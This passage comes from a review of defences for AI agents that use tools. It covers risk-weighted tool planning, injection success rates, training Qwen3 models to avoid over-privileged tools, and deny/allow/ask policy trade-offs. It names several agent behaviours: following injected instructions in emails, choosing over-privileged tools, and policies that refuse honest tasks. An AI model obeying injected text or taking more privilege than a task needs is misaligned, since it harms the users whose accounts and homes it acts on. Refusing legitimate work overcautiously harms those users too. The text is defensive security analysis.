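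The host chooses the path with the lowest score:

score = number of steps + λ × total risk

Reading a file has a risk of 0, a reversible change 1, and an irreversible or outwardly visible action 4. Suppose one path reaches the goal in a single irreversible step and another takes four harmless steps. With λ = 2, the irreversible path scores 1 + 2 × 4 = 9 and the harmless path scores 4, so the host takes the harmless path. With λ = 0.5, the irreversible path scores only 3, so the host takes that one instead. If the user hasn't authorised the irreversible step, the host then blocks it and the task fails.

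The researchers tested this with 100 simulated tools and a simple program that always obeys an injected instruction if the tool it names is visible:

| Tools the host shows | Risky tools visible per step | Injections that succeed |
|---|---:|---:|
| All 100 | 26 | 100% |
| The ten best keyword matches | 2.66 | 100% |
| Those that could run now | 1.51 | 75% |
| The next one on a path to the goal | 0.20 | 25% |
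| The same, with RACG's limits (λ = 2) | 0.18 | 0% |

*Results from Iyer and Suresh Babu.*

With λ = 2, RACG completed every ordinary task. With λ = 0.5, it still stopped all the injections, but half of the tasks that needed a risky tool failed. Seven commercial and open language models gave the same figures as the simple program, 25% without RACG's limits and 0% with them. The figures match mostly because of the test's design, since a quarter of the tasks contained a risky shortcut and a model cannot run a tool that the host blocks.

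The result depends largely on two assumptions. The first is that an attacker cannot create an authorisation fact, and the paper confirms that the defence fails if injected text can do so. The second is that the host knows the exact goal. Each benchmark task states the goal as a fact to bring about, such as "email sent", whereas a real user describes it in a sentence.

An instruction in Dana's email can't trigger send_email while the tool is hidden. But if the user has asked for a reply, the tool appears a few steps later, while the attacker's words are still in the context. The model could then follow them and change the recipient or the text. Iyer and Suresh Babu list wrong arguments to an authorised tool among the attacks their method doesn't prevent.

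### Training a model to prefer modest tools

All these controls restrict the agent from outside. Yang and colleagues, who built the benchmark of over-privileged tool choices, distinguish such controls from a model's own behaviour. They cite SEAgent and MiniScope, a 2025 framework for authorising tool calls under least privilege, as examples of external controls. To change a model's behaviour, they trained three small Qwen3 models in two stages.

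The models first learned from 1,994 worked examples in which an agent compares the permissions of its tools and retries after a temporary error. They were then trained on about 1,200 further requests, with a reward for each attempt. An attempt earned 1 point if it finished using only lower-privilege tools and 0.3 if it moved to a higher-privilege tool after trying all the lower-privilege ones. It lost 1 point if it moved earlier. Small adjustments to the reward discouraged long answers.

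After training, Qwen3-8B made over-privileged choices in 27.0% of scenarios, down from 64.9%. The smaller Qwen3-4B ended at 39.7%, and a version of it that reasons at length before acting ended at 18.9%. Scores on general tests of knowledge, mathematics and tool use stayed at 96% to 100% of their earlier values.

The benchmark probably overstates how well the method works. The training tasks differ from the test tasks, but in both, a low-privilege tool fails on its first call and works on the second. A model could do well by learning to retry once, which won't help when a real service stays down for an hour. Even the best of the three models chose excessive privileges in nearly a fifth of scenarios, so a host would still need a monitor. The training could make the monitor less annoying, however, because the agent would propose fewer calls that have to be refused.

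### Guessing what the request requires

Every policy for a task is a guess at the minimal set of actions the task needs. Ji and colleagues leave the choice of that set to an imagined judge. A policy that allows too few actions blocks legitimate work, while one that allows too many leaves room for an attack. The guess is hardest for requests such as "read the guest's message and deal with it".

Suppose the owner makes that request 1,000 times. In 40 cases, an honest guest has written that he is locked out, and the owner would want the door opened. In 10 cases, a stranger has written the same words from the guest's account. In the other 950, nobody needs the door opened. Assume the model proposes to open it for all 40 honest requests and all 10 from strangers, and that the owner, when asked, approves all the honest requests and mistakenly approves 2 from strangers.

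| Rule for open_front_door | Honest guests left outside | Strangers let in | Questions to the owner |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Deny | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| Allow | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Ask | 0 | 2 | 50 |

Denying is better than allowing when letting in one stranger is more than four times as bad as leaving one guest outside. That is surely true of opening a front door, but it may not be true of switching on the porch light. Asking the owner looks best here, but only because she catches eight strangers out of ten. If approval fatigue reduced that to two, she would let in eight.

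As with the daughter's ID, no rule about the message itself could distinguish honest cases from dishonest ones. The host would need other evidence, such as a camera at the door or a code that only the guest knows.

The same calculation works for measured error rates. Suppose a stricter policy raises the share of honest tasks it refuses by Δf and lowers the share of attacks it misses by Δm. With H honest tasks and A attacks, it pays to adopt the policy if

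A × Δm × (cost of a missed attack) > H × Δf × (cost of a false denial)

Adding the sandbox in Jing's system reduced missed attacks from 30.8% to 7.7%, but it also raised false denials from zero to 6 of the 54 ordinary tasks, or 11.1%. For 1,000 ordinary tasks and 10 attacks, the sandbox would stop about 2.3 more attacks and refuse about 111 more ordinary tasks, or about 48 refusals for each additional attack stopped. If one task in 1,000 were an attack, there would be about 480 refusals for each additional attack stopped.

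Some of these false denials are avoidable. The gate in Jing's system permitted work in a temporary folder that the sandbox then refused, because the two had different lists of permitted locations. Making the lists agree would reduce false denials without requiring better guesses about what the user meant, but adding the folder to the sandbox's list would also let an attacker write there.
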